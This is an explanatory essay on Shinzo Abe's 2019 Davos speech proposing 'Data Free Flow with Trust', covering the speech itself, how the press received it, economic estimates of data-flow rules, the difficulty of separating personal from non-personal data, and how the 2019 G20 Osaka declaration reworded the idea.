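# Shinzo Abe's 2019 Davos speech proposing "Data Free Flow with Trust"

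## What Abe said at Davos and why he said it there

Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) is a proposal for international rules on data. Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, presented it on 23 January 2019 in a speech to the World Economic Forum, the yearly gathering of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He wanted medical, industrial and other useful data to cross borders freely, while governments protected personal data, intellectual property and security secrets. A new process, which he named the Osaka Track, would produce the rules. Leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) would start it at their summit in Osaka that June, and it would run under the World Trade Organization (WTO).

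The G20 is a forum where the leaders of large economies issue non-binding declarations. In 2019 it comprised 19 countries and the European Union, which together produced more than 80 per cent of world GDP, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *What is the G20 Summit?* The WTO, which had 164 member governments in 2019, is where governments negotiate binding trade rules. Its members run it and normally decide by consensus, according to the WTO's *Who we are* (2024). The Hinrich Foundation's *How does the WTO's consensus-based decision-making process work?* defines consensus as no member present at the meeting formally objecting. A proposal can therefore pass even if some members dislike it, but any member present can block it by objecting.

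A cross-border data flow occurs when someone sends data from one country to another, or stores or reads it there. For example, a hospital might send scans to a laboratory abroad, or a firm might keep its payroll on a foreign server. Data localisation is a legal requirement that companies store or process certain data inside the country. Stephanie Segal, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave two examples in *Whose Rules?*, a CSIS commentary on Abe's proposal. An Indian bill of 2018 would have required companies to store personal data in India, and China's rule covered "important data" and all "critical information infrastructure". Abe called his subject "data governance", a phrase Segal used to mean the rules on how anyone collects, processes, stores and uses data.

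### The occasion

Abe had returned to office on 26 December 2012 and was starting his seventh year. He had last spoken at Davos in 2014, when he promised to end Japan's stagnation with "Abenomics", a mix of government spending, very loose monetary policy and structural reform. This time, The Japan Times (2019) reported, he flew in from Moscow and came as chair of the first G20 summit Japan would host.

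Abe had less competition for attention than usual. The American, British and French leaders had all cancelled, leaving him one of only three leaders from the Group of Seven rich democracies at the meeting, according to Arab News' *Japan PM Shinzo Abe uses Davos address to put trade, climate change* (2019), which drew on Reuters reporting. The United States and China were in the middle of a tariff war. Washington was also blocking new appointments to the WTO's top court, and RTÉ's *Japan's Abe to put trade, climate at top of G20 to-do list* noted that some analysts expected the organisation would soon be unable to issue binding rulings. Abe's proposal to put a new subject "under the roof of the WTO" therefore also implied that the organisation had a future.

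Abe had trade and electoral reasons to want a successful G20 summit. The Trump administration was threatening tariffs on Japanese cars and pressing Tokyo to open its farm market in two-way talks, where Japan was the weaker party. Analysts told Reuters that a multilateral approach to trade frictions could help Tokyo fend off that pressure. People close to Abe also said he hoped the summit would lift his poll ratings before an upper house election that summer. Both remarks concern the G20 agenda as a whole, so they explain his interest in a successful summit better than his choice of data as its theme.

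Anu Anand offered a more specific reason why Abe chose to talk about data in *Why Japan's leader wants to share global data* (2019), a radio report for the American programme Marketplace. In the report, the BBC correspondent Joe Miller said that Japan wanted to lead the world in artificial intelligence, and that no single country could gather enough data to train it.

### The speech in order

Abe spoke in English for about half an hour. The full text of his speech, "Toward a New Era of 'Hope-Driven Economy'", published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2019), is roughly 1,950 words long.

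Abe opened with about 470 words on Japan's recovery. He said that in 2012 people had thought Japan could not grow because its population was ageing and shrinking. Since then the working-age population had fallen by 4.5 million, yet two million more women and two million more people over 65 were at work, and GDP had grown by 10.9 per cent. A new law would admit up to 340,000 skilled foreign workers over five years. Abe concluded that hope is the most important factor for growth, so even an ageing country can grow as a "hope-driven economy", the idea behind the speech's title.

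He then turned to Osaka and said he would discuss "two big issues, only two". He spent about 675 words on data governance, just over a third of the speech and more than on any other subject, and then about 450 on climate innovation. He cited the need for net zero carbon emissions by around 2050, promised to cut the cost of producing hydrogen by at least 90 per cent by 2050, and asked for a worldwide commitment to keep plastics out of the sea, all without restraining economic activity.

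Abe went beyond the two issues with a "third and last point" of about 200 words, on Japan's commitment to a rules-based international order. He cited two large trade agreements. TPP11, the Pacific pact that eleven countries had kept alive after the United States left, had been in effect since 30 December, and the Economic Partnership Agreement with the European Union was due to start on 1 February. He asked his listeners to "rebuild trust toward the system for international trade" and called on the United States, Europe and Japan to change WTO rules, above all those on government subsidies. He returned to the Osaka Track for one sentence, saying it would make the WTO more relevant. He closed briefly by looking ahead to the Tokyo Olympics and the coming change of emperor.

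### The data passage, step by step

Abe began by saying he wanted people to remember Osaka as the "summit that started world-wide data governance". In the next sentence he named the Osaka Track and placed it under the WTO, before he had said anything about what the track should decide.

Next he argued that the matter was urgent. People were creating more than 2.5 quintillion bytes (2.5 billion gigabytes) of data every day. "A delay of one year means we will be light years behind," he said.

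Abe then described the rules he had in mind by dividing data into two classes. He said governments must be able to put personal data, and data embodying intellectual property or national security intelligence, "under careful protection". But there should be "no borders, repeat, no borders" for "medical, industrial, traffic and other most useful, non-personal, anonymous data". He called the regime to be built "D.F.F.T., Data Free Flow with Trust", and added "non-personal data, needless to say", so the free flow, as he formulated it, covered only the second class.

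In the middle of the passage, Abe turned to the benefits of data. He described "Society 5.0", the Japanese government's name for a future society organised around data, AI, connected devices and robotics, and compared data to gasoline as the fuel of growth. He then returned to the WTO, complaining that people who talked about reforming it were still thinking about goods, for which distance and borders matter, and had "yet to catch up" with an economy that runs on data. He said DFFT should top the new agenda.

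Abe asked, "Why not start the Osaka Track, and make it a very fast track?" He hoped the United States, Europe, Japan, China, India and the "leap frogging countries in Africa" would join in "breathing fresh life into the WTO".

That list is the most ambitious part of the passage, because it put the governments that most wanted free flow in the same negotiation as the two whose localisation rules Segal singled out a few weeks later. Abe did not mention localisation. He also did not say how the track would relate to existing WTO talks, what a first agreement might contain or when it should be ready.

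### Tokyo and Brussels in the same week

On 21 January, two days before the speech, the Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese daily, reported some details that Abe would leave out. Its report was published abroad as Asia News Network's *Japan proposes creating global rules on data flow in Davos speech* (2019). The unnamed sources knew the draft well enough to give the gasoline line almost as Abe would deliver it. They said that he wanted negotiations among WTO members and hoped for an agreement in Osaka to launch them. They also said the TPP would be a model for the new rules. At a meeting in Tokyo on 19 January, Abe had told ministers from the TPP countries that the pact's "clear provisions on the free flow of data" would serve as a model for future international rules. The TPP prohibits excessive restrictions on moving data, and Abe wanted a similar clause in the new rules. The newspaper expected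 difficulty because China and others would probably insist on keeping their own rules.

The Yomiuri's preview described rules for "personal and corporate data", but Abe at Davos confined free flow to non-personal data. The drafters may have narrowed the proposal in the two days before the speech, or the newspaper may have summarised it loosely, since rules on personal data need not let it flow freely.

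In a separate agreement on personal data, Japan and the European Union recognised each other's privacy laws as equivalent on 23 January, the day of the speech. The Mission of Japan to the EU's *The framework for mutual and smooth transfer of personal data* (2019) gives this date and the legal basis for each decision. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission acted under Article 24 of the country's privacy act, and the European Commission acted under Article 45 of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 45 lets companies send personal data to a country without extra safeguards once the Commission has found that country's protection adequate. The two decisions covered more than 640 million people and a third of the world's GDP. In their *Joint Statement*, Kumazawa and Jourová (2019), the officials responsible, called the result "the world's largest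 area of safe data transfers" and credited it to "strong laws and robust enforcement" on both sides.

Abe did not mention this in his speech, though he praised the trade agreement with the EU at some length. The EU's position on data and trade makes the omission less surprising. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers on the Japan adequacy decision* (2019) says that privacy is "not a commodity to be traded" and that talks on data protection and trade have to follow separate tracks. The trade agreement itself, as CSIS pointed out, contained no promise of free data flow, only a commitment to "reassess" the need for one within three years. A proposal to negotiate the flow of personal data at the WTO would have conflicted with the EU's position. Limiting the proposal to non-personal data avoided that conflict, at least on paper.

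### How the press and commentators took it

Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, spoke at Davos later the same day and gave Abe his most prominent endorsement. In her *Speech by Federal Chancellor Angela Merkel at the 49th World Economic Forum* (2019), she said she was "delighted" that he would use the G20 presidency to launch global data governance, and called the G20 "a very good format" for the subject. But her concern differed from his. She contrasted the United States, where private companies hold most data, with China, where the state has extensive access to it, and said neither approach matched her idea of privacy.

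Most news agencies led with trade. The Reuters reports carried by Arab News and RTÉ opened with Abe's wish to rebuild trust in the trading system and mentioned data in a clause or two further down. Bloomberg's report, published in Business Standard as *Japan committed to enhance free, open, rules-based international order*, called the remark about subsidies a "veiled swipe at Beijing" and left out the data proposal. The Associated Press also left it out of *Japan's Abe touts trade deals, calls for change*. The reporters built these stories on about a tenth of the speech. Abe had given them a quotable line there, and because of the tariff war, their readers were waiting to hear what he said about trade.

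Fewer outlets led with data. *Abe pushes for G20 unity on data, trade and environment* (2019), by the German agency DPA in the Daily Mirror, listed data first among the topics in its title. *Abe calls for global data governance under WTO* (2019), a news report which Switzerland's Science and Technology Office Tokyo passed on, was one of the few to lead with the proposal and describe both classes of data correctly. The World Economic Forum titled the full text of the speech with a line from the section on recovery, *'Defeatism about Japan is now defeated'*.

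Several journalists mistook the proposal for a plan to regulate technology companies. Claire Zillman of Fortune, in *At Davos, World Leaders Are Calling for Tech Regulation* (2019), placed Abe in a "growing chorus" with Merkel and South Africa's president, and contrasted them with Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, who thought it was far too early for such rules. AJOT, a freight trade journal, wrote that Japan would propose a system to oversee private data. That nearly reverses the emphasis of the speech, in which the most emphatic phrase was "no borders". The mistake is understandable, because privacy was an "inescapable theme" of the meeting, as Robert Hackett reported in *Who Should Govern Your Data?* (2019), and "data governance" sounds more like supervision than free trade.

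Closer readings of the proposal appeared in February. The Diplomat's *Japan Calls for Global Consensus on Data Governance* (2019) described it as an "inclusive pitch" to other leaders, including China's. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute and a former member of the Bank of Japan's policy board, was less sure that it was inclusive. In *Development of international rules for data distribution led by Japan* (2019), he suspected that developed countries wanted to regain the lead in rule-making from China, whose cybersecurity law had been in force since June 2017. He also allowed that Japan might be trying to calm the quarrel between Washington and Beijing, and he warned that rules designed to restrain China would only make it more protectionist. The speech fits the milder reading better, because China appears in the data passage only as an invited partner, and the pointed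 remark about subsidies comes later.

The warmest of these assessments was Segal's, published by CSIS. She thought Abe was right to treat data as an international problem, because separate national regimes would fragment the digital economy. But she expected "significant challenges", since the trade agreements that already covered data left out China, India and other large emerging markets. A writer for CircleID (2019), a website about internet infrastructure, was hostile, complaining that Abe had not given "a single reason" for trust and that the WTO was hardly known for the openness and equal partnership that trust requires.

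On 5 March a commentator in The Japan Times wrote that the plan for a global rule on big data had attracted "particular interest" at Davos, though the first day's coverage suggested less. The Japanese government also wanted readers to remember the Osaka Track, and opened with it in the abridged speech its magazine printed that spring, JapanGov's *Toward a New Era of "Hope-Driven Economy"* (2019).

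## Data as the fuel of growth

Abe scattered his economic reasons through the data passage. Put in order, they make an argument with four premises:

1. Growth now runs on data, and will for decades.
2. Data is worth more when it can cross borders.
3. Individuals and the poor will share in the gains.
4. Delay is costly, because the amount of data grows so fast.

He concluded that governments should free the flow of non-personal data, and start at once.

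The trade proposal depends on the second premise, that distance and borders need not matter for data, but Abe argued for it least. He remarked that they matter for goods and left his audience to infer the rest. He said more about how data could help the poor, calling for it to be made "a great gap buster", according to the text published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. In Society 5.0, data would replace capital as the thing that "connects and drives everything", and individuals would benefit rather than big, capital-intensive industries. Medicine and schooling would reach small villages in sub-Saharan Africa.

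### The comparison with gasoline

Abe illustrated the first premise by comparing data to gasoline. When John D. Rockefeller was building Standard Oil, Abe said, no one knew what to do with gasoline, so people dumped it into the Cuyahoga River, where it often caught fire. Three or four decades passed before anyone understood its value, and by about 1920 it was powering cars and aeroplanes. Similarly, mass use of the internet began around 1995, but it took more than two decades to find that data was driving the economy. Abe returned to the comparison in May, telling a Tokyo conference that data is as important now as petroleum was in the last century (Okutsu, 2019, *Abe Calls for WTO Reform and Free Flow of Data*).

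The story works well enough to show how late people recognise value, but less well as an account of what data is. Burning a litre of gasoline uses it up, whereas any number of people can use the same data at once, and copying it costs almost nothing. Economists at the WTO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, therefore warn that calling data the "new oil" can mislead. Their *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) gives the example of 100 health records, which one health service can use for cancer research while another uses them to treat patients remotely, without either using them up.

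A hospital that sends anonymous scans abroad still has them, whereas a country that exports gasoline has less left for itself. Governments therefore have less reason to hoard data than fuel, which supports Abe's case for letting data flow across borders.

Other features of data weaken Abe's argument. Whoever holds data can still stop others from using it, and the same economists note that more websites have been blocking the programs that collect their contents since the rise of generative AI. Data also gains value when combined with other data, which favours firms that already have a lot. And data has to be processed to be useful, just as gasoline was waste until people had engines to burn it in. Processing requires computing power, software and skilled staff, and Abe did not say how poorer countries would get them.

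### Volume, value and delay

For the fourth premise Abe relied on his figure of 2.5 quintillion bytes a day, which "one estimate" put at 250,000 times the printed material in the US Library of Congress. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the size that the estimate assumed for the library:

2.5 × 10^18 bytes ÷ 2.5 × 10^5 = 10^13 bytes, or 10 terabytes.

Ten terabytes can hold ten million books at a megabyte of plain text each. Scanned images of the same pages would take up far more space, so the multiple of 250,000 would have been smaller if the estimate had counted images instead of text.

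Measuring data by volume does not show how valuable it is. Forecasts by Cisco, a maker of network equipment, implied that video would make up about 70 per cent of internet traffic by 2022, but a film takes up vastly more space than a hospital's list of its patients' allergies. The OECD and WTO economists write that data is "valued at use, not at volume". A spreadsheet of 100 purchases may be as large as one of 100 health records, but a retailer will value the purchases more, and a health service will value the health records more.

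A daily total also doesn't show how much harm a year's delay would do. Data that nobody uses this year is usually still there next year, and may be worth more once it can be combined with other data. Abe had a better reason for haste, which he did not give. Governments were putting up barriers to data flows. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that campaigns against such barriers, counted 67 data localisation measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021 (*How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost*, 2021).

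The OECD's *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* lists 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023, fewer than ITIF's earlier count. More than two-thirds of them combined local storage with a ban on sending the data abroad. The lower total does not mean that governments had relented, because the OECD counted only explicit requirements to store or process data at home, while ITIF's broader definition included some restrictions on transfers. Japan's government, which had an interest in the subject, paid for the whole OECD paper, as Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) disclose.

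Neither series has later figures, but there is little sign of a retreat. Cullen International's *Global trends in cloud regulation* (2025) reports that eight of the 14 jurisdictions it examined require companies to store at least some personal data locally. The OECD found that 44 countries introduced or significantly changed their rules on cross-border data between 2014 and 2025. Some, such as South Korea, eased transfers, while others, such as Kazakhstan, forbade them. The US government's 2026 report on foreign trade barriers named more than 30 countries, including Japan, according to the Canadian law professor Michael Geist. Geist's *The Global Battle for Data Control* (2026) recounts that Washington objected to a ¥72.5 billion Japanese AI infrastructure subsidy that largely excludes foreign companies.

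### Estimates of what data flows are worth

Economists have no good way to measure how much growth comes from data, but digital trade, meaning goods and services that customers order or receive online, offers a rough guide. *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) cites figures showing that it grew from $1.1 trillion in 1995 to $5.1 trillion in 2018, about 1.3 times as fast as other trade. By 2018 it made up 24 per cent of world trade. Abe's claim that gasoline no longer fuels growth is rhetoric, but these figures fit his claim that data increasingly does.

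Two studies give more direct evidence that data restrictions reduce trade. ITIF estimated that a one-point rise on its scale of data restrictiveness cuts a country's gross trade output by 7 per cent. Sun and Trefler, in a 2023 paper that the OECD and WTO economists cite, found that digital services that adopt AI gain ten times as many foreign users, but that the effect is only half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows.

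Such estimates cover the costs of restrictions but not their benefits. The OECD and WTO study tried to count both, which makes it the closest thing to an economic test of DFFT. It sorts national rules into four categories. Some countries have no rules on data transfers. Others have "open safeguards", under which companies choose how to protect the data and are accountable for any misuse. Under "pre-authorised safeguards", a public authority approves destinations or standard contracts in advance. In the strictest category, governments decide on transfers case by case.

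The authors then estimated what it would cost exporters if a country changed category. They used past trade data to measure how exports respond to an OECD index of restrictions on digital trade, and converted a change in the index into an equivalent change in trade costs:

cost change = exp(−ΔR × β ÷ θ) − 1

Here ΔR is the change in the index, β is the response of a sector's exports to the index, and θ is the sensitivity of those exports to trade costs. β is negative because restrictions reduce exports, so a stricter regime raises costs. Moving from safeguards to case-by-case approval adds 0.04 to the index, which raises export costs by about 23 per cent for "other business services" but by only 1.6 per cent for computer equipment.

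For the benefits of trust, they asked businesses. Firms thought on average that open safeguards would raise their data-management costs by 9.5 per cent and their sales by 13.5 per cent. For pre-authorised safeguards the figures were nearly 11 and 12.5 per cent. The authors used the ratio of sales gains to costs to work out how much more customers would pay for products from countries with safeguards. Finally they put both effects into the WTO's model of the world economy, which traces how a change in one industry or country spreads to others. These were the results for the world as a whole:

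| Scenario | Change in exports | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Every country drops its rules on data flows | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| Every country adopts open or pre-authorised safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Rival geopolitical blocs restrict flows to each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| Every country requires case-by-case approval | −8.45% | −4.53% |

By the study's figures, combining free flow with safeguards works better than either free flow or control alone. If every country dropped its rules, trade would become cheaper, but customers' loss of trust would outweigh the saving. High-income countries would lose the most, over 2 per cent of GDP according to the study's summary and around 1.5 per cent according to its main text.

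In a separate simulation of localisation, abolishing all existing measures would raise world GDP by only 0.18 per cent, and requiring firms everywhere to keep a local copy of their data would hardly change it. If every country also banned firms from sending data abroad, world GDP would fall by 0.56 per cent with a ban limited to finance, telecommunications and computer services, and by 4.63 per cent with a ban across the whole economy. On these estimates, forbidding data to leave a country does far more economic harm than requiring a copy within reach of its auditors, which does little.

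The weak part of the study is its estimates of trust, which rest on 85 completed questionnaires. Of these, 25 came from Japan and three-quarters from larger firms, and about a third of respondents said they did not know what the costs or benefits would be. Without the assumed loss of trust, the model would show a gain from abolishing the rules. In the workshop slides *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, Andrenelli, Bekkers and colleagues (2026) called their joint treatment of costs and trust "a first stab" that needs better measures of trust. The four categories also come largely from privacy law, whereas Abe wanted free flow only for non-personal data, so the study tests the general idea of DFFT better than his version.

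### Who gains

The same model's results support Abe's claim about the poor surprisingly well. If every country adopted safeguards, GDP would rise by about 5 per cent in low-income economies and 4.3 per cent in lower-middle-income ones, against 0.5 per cent in rich ones. Poorer countries have the most to gain because many have either no rules, which makes foreigners hesitate to send them data, or very strict ones. The paper concluded that restricting data flows to build up a domestic digital industry might be counterproductive.

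Critics of free flow expect the opposite. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, warned that developing countries could become "mere providers of raw data" to global platforms and then have to pay for the knowledge extracted from it. UNCTAD's *Inequalities threaten wider divide as digital economy data flows surge* (2021) reports that four companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Google and Microsoft) earned 67 per cent of the world's cloud infrastructure revenue in the last quarter of 2020. In the least developed countries, only 20 per cent of people used the internet, typically over slow and relatively expensive connections. The villagers in Abe's speech would need a connection before they could receive lessons or diagnoses from abroad.

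This complaint is usually called "digital colonialism". *'Digital colonialism'* (Hicks, 2019) used the term to explain why India, Indonesia and South Africa had refused to sign the Osaka declaration on data. An LSE blog post (2021) applied it to the WTO talks, arguing that the talks would take the resources of poorer countries, give little back and entrench the technology giants. The Indian government made a milder version of the complaint in a draft e-commerce policy, "India's Data for India's Development", which proposed restricting data flows partly so that Indian firms would create high-value digital products at home.

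The Global Solutions Initiative's G20 policy brief *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows in the Development Context* acknowledges that some governments feel cheated of a fair share, but argues that free flow is "not a zero-sum game". Data creates value when someone uses it, so a government that keeps it in local buildings pays for the buildings without gaining the ability to analyse the data. On this view, open flows give small firms in poor countries cheaper cloud services and a wider choice of suppliers.

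That is a good answer to the charge that poor countries lose by sharing data, but a weaker one to the charge that the companies processing the data keep most of the profit. The OECD and WTO model cannot settle who keeps the profit, because it omits economies of scale and network effects (the tendency of a service to become more useful as more people join it). UNCTAD attributes the platforms' power to these and to privileged access to data. The paper presenting the model acknowledges the omission and says that no trade model with such features is available. Its figures also compare whole economies, so a few firms could receive most of a rise in a poor country's GDP.

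UNCTAD recommended international rules to spread the benefits of data more evenly, and more spending on poorer countries' ability to process data themselves. It did not recommend closing borders to data, and free flow might be compatible with both measures. But Abe proposed neither, and without them his description of data as a "gap buster" expresses only a hope.

### AI in the speech and at the G20

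Abe mentioned artificial intelligence once, saying that Society 5.0 would make cities more livable for people from all walks of life through "AI, IoT and robotics". IoT, the internet of things, means everyday devices that exchange data online. He said nothing about AI's risks or about rules for it. But The Diplomat reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called at the same meeting for new global norms on data, privacy and AI together.

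G20 trade and digital ministers took up both subjects at a meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, that June. Their joint statement, issued on the 9th, endorsed DFFT and welcomed the idea of a "human-centered future society", citing Society 5.0 as Japan's version (G20, 2019). It also adopted non-binding AI principles, drawn from an OECD recommendation, that cover inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Unlike Abe, the ministers acknowledged that AI might disrupt jobs and threaten privacy and security. But they discussed data flow and AI separately, with no mention of AI in the paragraphs on data flow or of cross-border data transfers in those on AI.

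On 29 June, as the Osaka summit closed, the software trade association BSA (2019) welcomed the leaders' support for DFFT and predicted that such a framework would improve technology such as AI, "driving job creation and economic growth". Its members sell business software, including cloud computing and AI services, and would be among the first to profit from fewer restrictions on data flows.

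## Which data should flow, and what "trust" means

Abe's economic argument covered all kinds of data, but at Davos he proposed free flow only for "non-personal data, needless to say". He wanted personal data, intellectual property and security intelligence protected. This makes the word "trust" in the name puzzling, because he had excluded the data that people are most reluctant to entrust to others.

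Such a scheme could still require trust. Someone who sends a dataset abroad has to believe that it contains nothing personal or secret, and that no recipient can identify the people it describes. Even then, a rival firm or a foreign government might want the data for reasons unrelated to privacy. The amount of trust needed therefore depends partly on how cleanly people can separate the two classes of data.

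### Sorting the data

Medical data came first in Abe's list of what should flow. Suppose a hospital deletes the names from its patient records but leaves each patient's sex, date of birth and home town. In a town of 20,000 people, all under 80, sex and date of birth allow about 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400 combinations. If the residents fell evenly across them, the chance that a given resident shared a combination with nobody else would be:

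(1 − 1/58,400)^19,999 ≈ 0.71

About seven in ten residents would have a combination that no one else shared, so anyone who knew a patient's date of birth could probably pick out the record. The figure would be lower in a real population, because people cluster at some ages, but an admission date or a rare diagnosis would raise it again. If the hospital gave only the year of birth, about 125 residents would share each combination, but a researcher studying newborns could not tell a one-week-old from an eleven-month-old. Removing detail to protect patients makes the records less useful, and Abe wanted the "most useful" data to flow.

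Traffic data has the same problem. A count of the cars on a road identifies nobody, but a record of one car's movements often identifies its driver, even without the number plate, because the car spends most nights near the driver's home and most working days near the driver's job. In *Data Free Flow with Trust* (2025), Taro Kono, Japan's foreign minister in 2019 and later its digital minister, illustrates the value of data sharing with a single dataset that could help develop software for millions of self-driving cars. Such a dataset would probably have to record real journeys, which could identify the drivers.

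Secrecy makes factory data difficult to share. Maiko Meguro, who directs international data strategy at Japan's Digital Agency, told a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum that data from production lines could help check whether suppliers abroad obey labour and environmental rules, but is also a "highly confidential corporate secret" (Digital Watch's transcript, *WS #102 Harmonising approaches for data free flow with trust*, 2024). Such data falls into both classes on Abe's list, since it is industrial data that should flow and may embody intellectual property that governments should protect.

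Many datasets also mix the two kinds. A maintenance log might combine a machine's temperature readings with the names and shifts of the people who repaired it. If one personal column makes the whole log protected, much industrial data will stay in the country where it was collected. If the company may remove the names and send the rest, someone has to check that the shift times don't identify the workers.

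Bertrand de La Chapelle of the Data Sphere Initiative, a group that works on data governance, told the same session that the line between personal and non-personal data is not always clear. He also questioned the idea that data travels. Often a user abroad just sends a query to a database and gets an answer. With federated learning, developers can train an AI system on data held in several places without gathering it in one, and with homomorphic encryption they can compute on data without decrypting it. In such cases a government has to decide who may ask which questions, and sorting whole datasets into two classes does little to help it decide. Clarisse Girot, who heads the OECD's work on data flows and privacy, called these techniques extremely promising but warned that they are often expensive and can disrupt a company's business model.

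Japanese officials had not settled the matter five years after the speech. In March 2024, a government study group still listed sorting data along two axes (personal or non-personal, and public or private) among the questions for further international discussion, according to the Digital Agency's *第2回国際データガバナンス検討会の振り返り* (2024).

### Whose trust, and in whom

The World Economic Forum's *Paths Towards Free and Trusted Data Flows* (2020) traces many restrictions to a lack of confidence "that domestic objectives will be achieved if the data moves abroad". Trust in this sense covers several relationships, which need different remedies.

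The most familiar kind of trust is a person's confidence in a company. Kono cites Cambridge Analytica, a firm that illicitly collected data from Facebook accounts, as a case where a company's misuse of data could influence a country's politics. Privacy laws and penalties can help, and a government can do much of this work alone within its borders.

Once data leaves a country, that country's government has to rely on another country's law and regulators. The OECD's *Fostering cross-border data flows with trust* defines DFFT as data moving across borders while receiving "the desired oversight and protection" on the other side. Japan and the European Union expressed this kind of trust in each other through the privacy decisions they adopted on the day of Abe's speech.

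A good privacy law does not stop a foreign intelligence service from reading the data. Kono cites Edward Snowden's disclosures of surveillance programmes as a reason for governments to worry about who holds their citizens' data. David Pendle, a Microsoft lawyer who deals with government demands for user data, told the Internet Governance Forum session that the fear was exaggerated. He said Microsoft receives about 30,000 legal demands every six months and typically hands over the content of communications across a border in 50 to 55 cases. Only one case in the latest period involved a business customer.

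Those figures are reassuring about requests made through ordinary legal channels, but they leave out whatever governments collect without asking, which was the worry Snowden raised. Microsoft also has an interest in calming the foreign customers who buy its cloud services. OECD members have tried to build confidence with a declaration on how governments may obtain personal data from companies for policing and national security. Girot described the declaration as very difficult to negotiate. Police also stand to gain from greater trust. De La Chapelle said that investigators in some countries wait up to two years for electronic evidence stored abroad because trust is lacking.

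Data theft is another concern. Kono argues that treaties alone cannot deal with it, because data is easy to copy, and that governments have to combine them with encryption, anonymisation and offline storage. Governments sometimes keep data within their borders for security, but Robyn Greene of Meta told the forum that this can backfire, because defenders need to see attacks in many countries to recognise a new one. Meta would benefit from fewer restrictions, though her argument does not depend on that.

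A country may have one kind of trust in a partner without the others. Encryption protects a file from thieves, but a company that holds the key may have to open the file for its government. Privacy law matters little for the non-personal data in Abe's proposal, while spying and theft are serious risks, especially for a manufacturer. Trust was therefore relevant even to the narrow version he presented at Davos, but it could not remove every barrier. Pendle acknowledged that some governments restrict data flows to make room for domestic technology companies. Such a government might keep its restrictions even if it trusted its partners completely.

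### From Davos to Osaka

Within months, Abe stopped limiting the proposal to non-personal data. In a Tokyo speech on 30 May, *A Japan Moving Forward, and the Future Being Built Together with Asia*, Abe (2019) described DFFT as an attempt to allow "the free flow of data under rules we can all count upon". He used similar wording, "rules upon which all can rely", in a column carried by Asia Times before the summit. At Davos, he had relied mainly on excluding sensitive data to secure trust, but he now wanted to secure it with rules, which could in principle cover any data.

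In Tokyo he also gave the economic reason he had left out in January. He said the benefits of data multiply when it is networked, so even "a single closed-off room" causes losses across the whole network. Taken literally, this counts against his own Davos scheme, because a store of personal data that is not allowed to leave the country is such a room.

The G20 ministers who met in Tsukuba on 9 June did not limit DFFT to non-personal data either. The G20 leaders used almost the same words in their Osaka declaration of 29 June (G20, 2019). Both groups promised to address "challenges related to privacy, data protection, intellectual property rights, and security" and said that countries' legal frameworks, "both domestic and international", should be respected.

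Much of this was old. Hazra, Khan and Ignatov (2023), in *2022 G20 Bali Summit Final Compliance Report*, collect the wording that the G20 had agreed since its summit in Hangzhou, China, in 2016:

| Text | What should flow | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| G20, Hangzhou, 2016 | "information across borders" | Respect for frameworks on privacy, personal data and intellectual property |
| G20 leaders, Hamburg, 2017 | "information" | Respect for legal frameworks on the same subjects |
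| Abe, Davos, January 2019 | Non-personal, anonymous data | Protection for personal data, intellectual property and security intelligence |
| Abe, Tokyo, May 2019 | Data | Rules that everyone can count on |
| G20 leaders, Osaka, June 2019 | "data, information, ideas and knowledge" | Work on privacy, intellectual property and security; respect for domestic and international law |

The G20 had already said in 2016 that privacy frameworks were essential to "confidence and trust in the digital economy". At Osaka, Abe gave an existing compromise a name and got the leaders of the world's largest economies to adopt it. The leaders also put "data" alongside "information", added security to the list of concerns, and promised to encourage "interoperability", meaning that countries' rules should work together without having to be identical.

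In 2017 the leaders promised to respect legal frameworks for privacy, data protection and intellectual property. Their 2019 sentence on legal frameworks did not specify any subjects, so a government could read it as covering any law it had, including one that required companies to store data within the country. Governments could therefore use the sentence to defend data localisation, even though Abe had coined "Data Free Flow with Trust" to promote free flow.

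### The case against a vague phrase

Privacy campaigners thought the G20 wrongly put the free flow of data ahead of privacy. Japan Press Weekly's *G20 Osaka Summit declaration on digital economy ignores privacy protection* (2019) objected that the separate, shorter declaration launching the Osaka Track did not mention privacy. The leaders' main declaration mentioned it only as a challenge to overcome so that data could flow more freely. Civil 20, which brings civil society groups' recommendations to the G20, gave the leaders' work on the digital economy one mark out of five. Its members complained that the leaders had never questioned whether free flow was desirable and had given human rights a low priority.

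The criticism is fair to the shorter declaration on its own, but the main declaration listed privacy first among its concerns, and Japan already had a privacy law that the EU considered adequate. The stronger criticism is that the G20 replaced the one concrete protection in Abe's speech, the exclusion of personal data, with only a promise to keep working.

Others found the concept too loose to use. Digital Watch's *Opportunities of Cross-Border Data Flow-DFFT for Development* records that participants in a 2023 forum session asked for clear definitions and a move from "general notions" of DFFT to "operational applications". Linkomies reports in *International DPAs stress data flows and prepare for AI roles* that even Girot, whose division at the OECD works on DFFT, conceded that the phrase can sound "a bit cryptic" to people who have not worked in privacy.

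Defenders of DFFT reply that its looseness was useful. Kono thinks a common regime for data is impossible in the short term, because Europe, the United States and China disagree about privacy and the role of the state. He sees DFFT's "inherent value" in keeping governments discussing how to secure trust despite those disagreements. Girot, who traces the underlying idea to the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, told the 2024 forum that DFFT was "nothing new" in many ways, but that it gave presidents and prime ministers a story they could follow about a subject they had left to specialists. Meguro said the popular comparison of data with oil gave a one-sided, trade-centred view, whereas Abe's use of "trust" brought trade, privacy and security officials into the same discussion.

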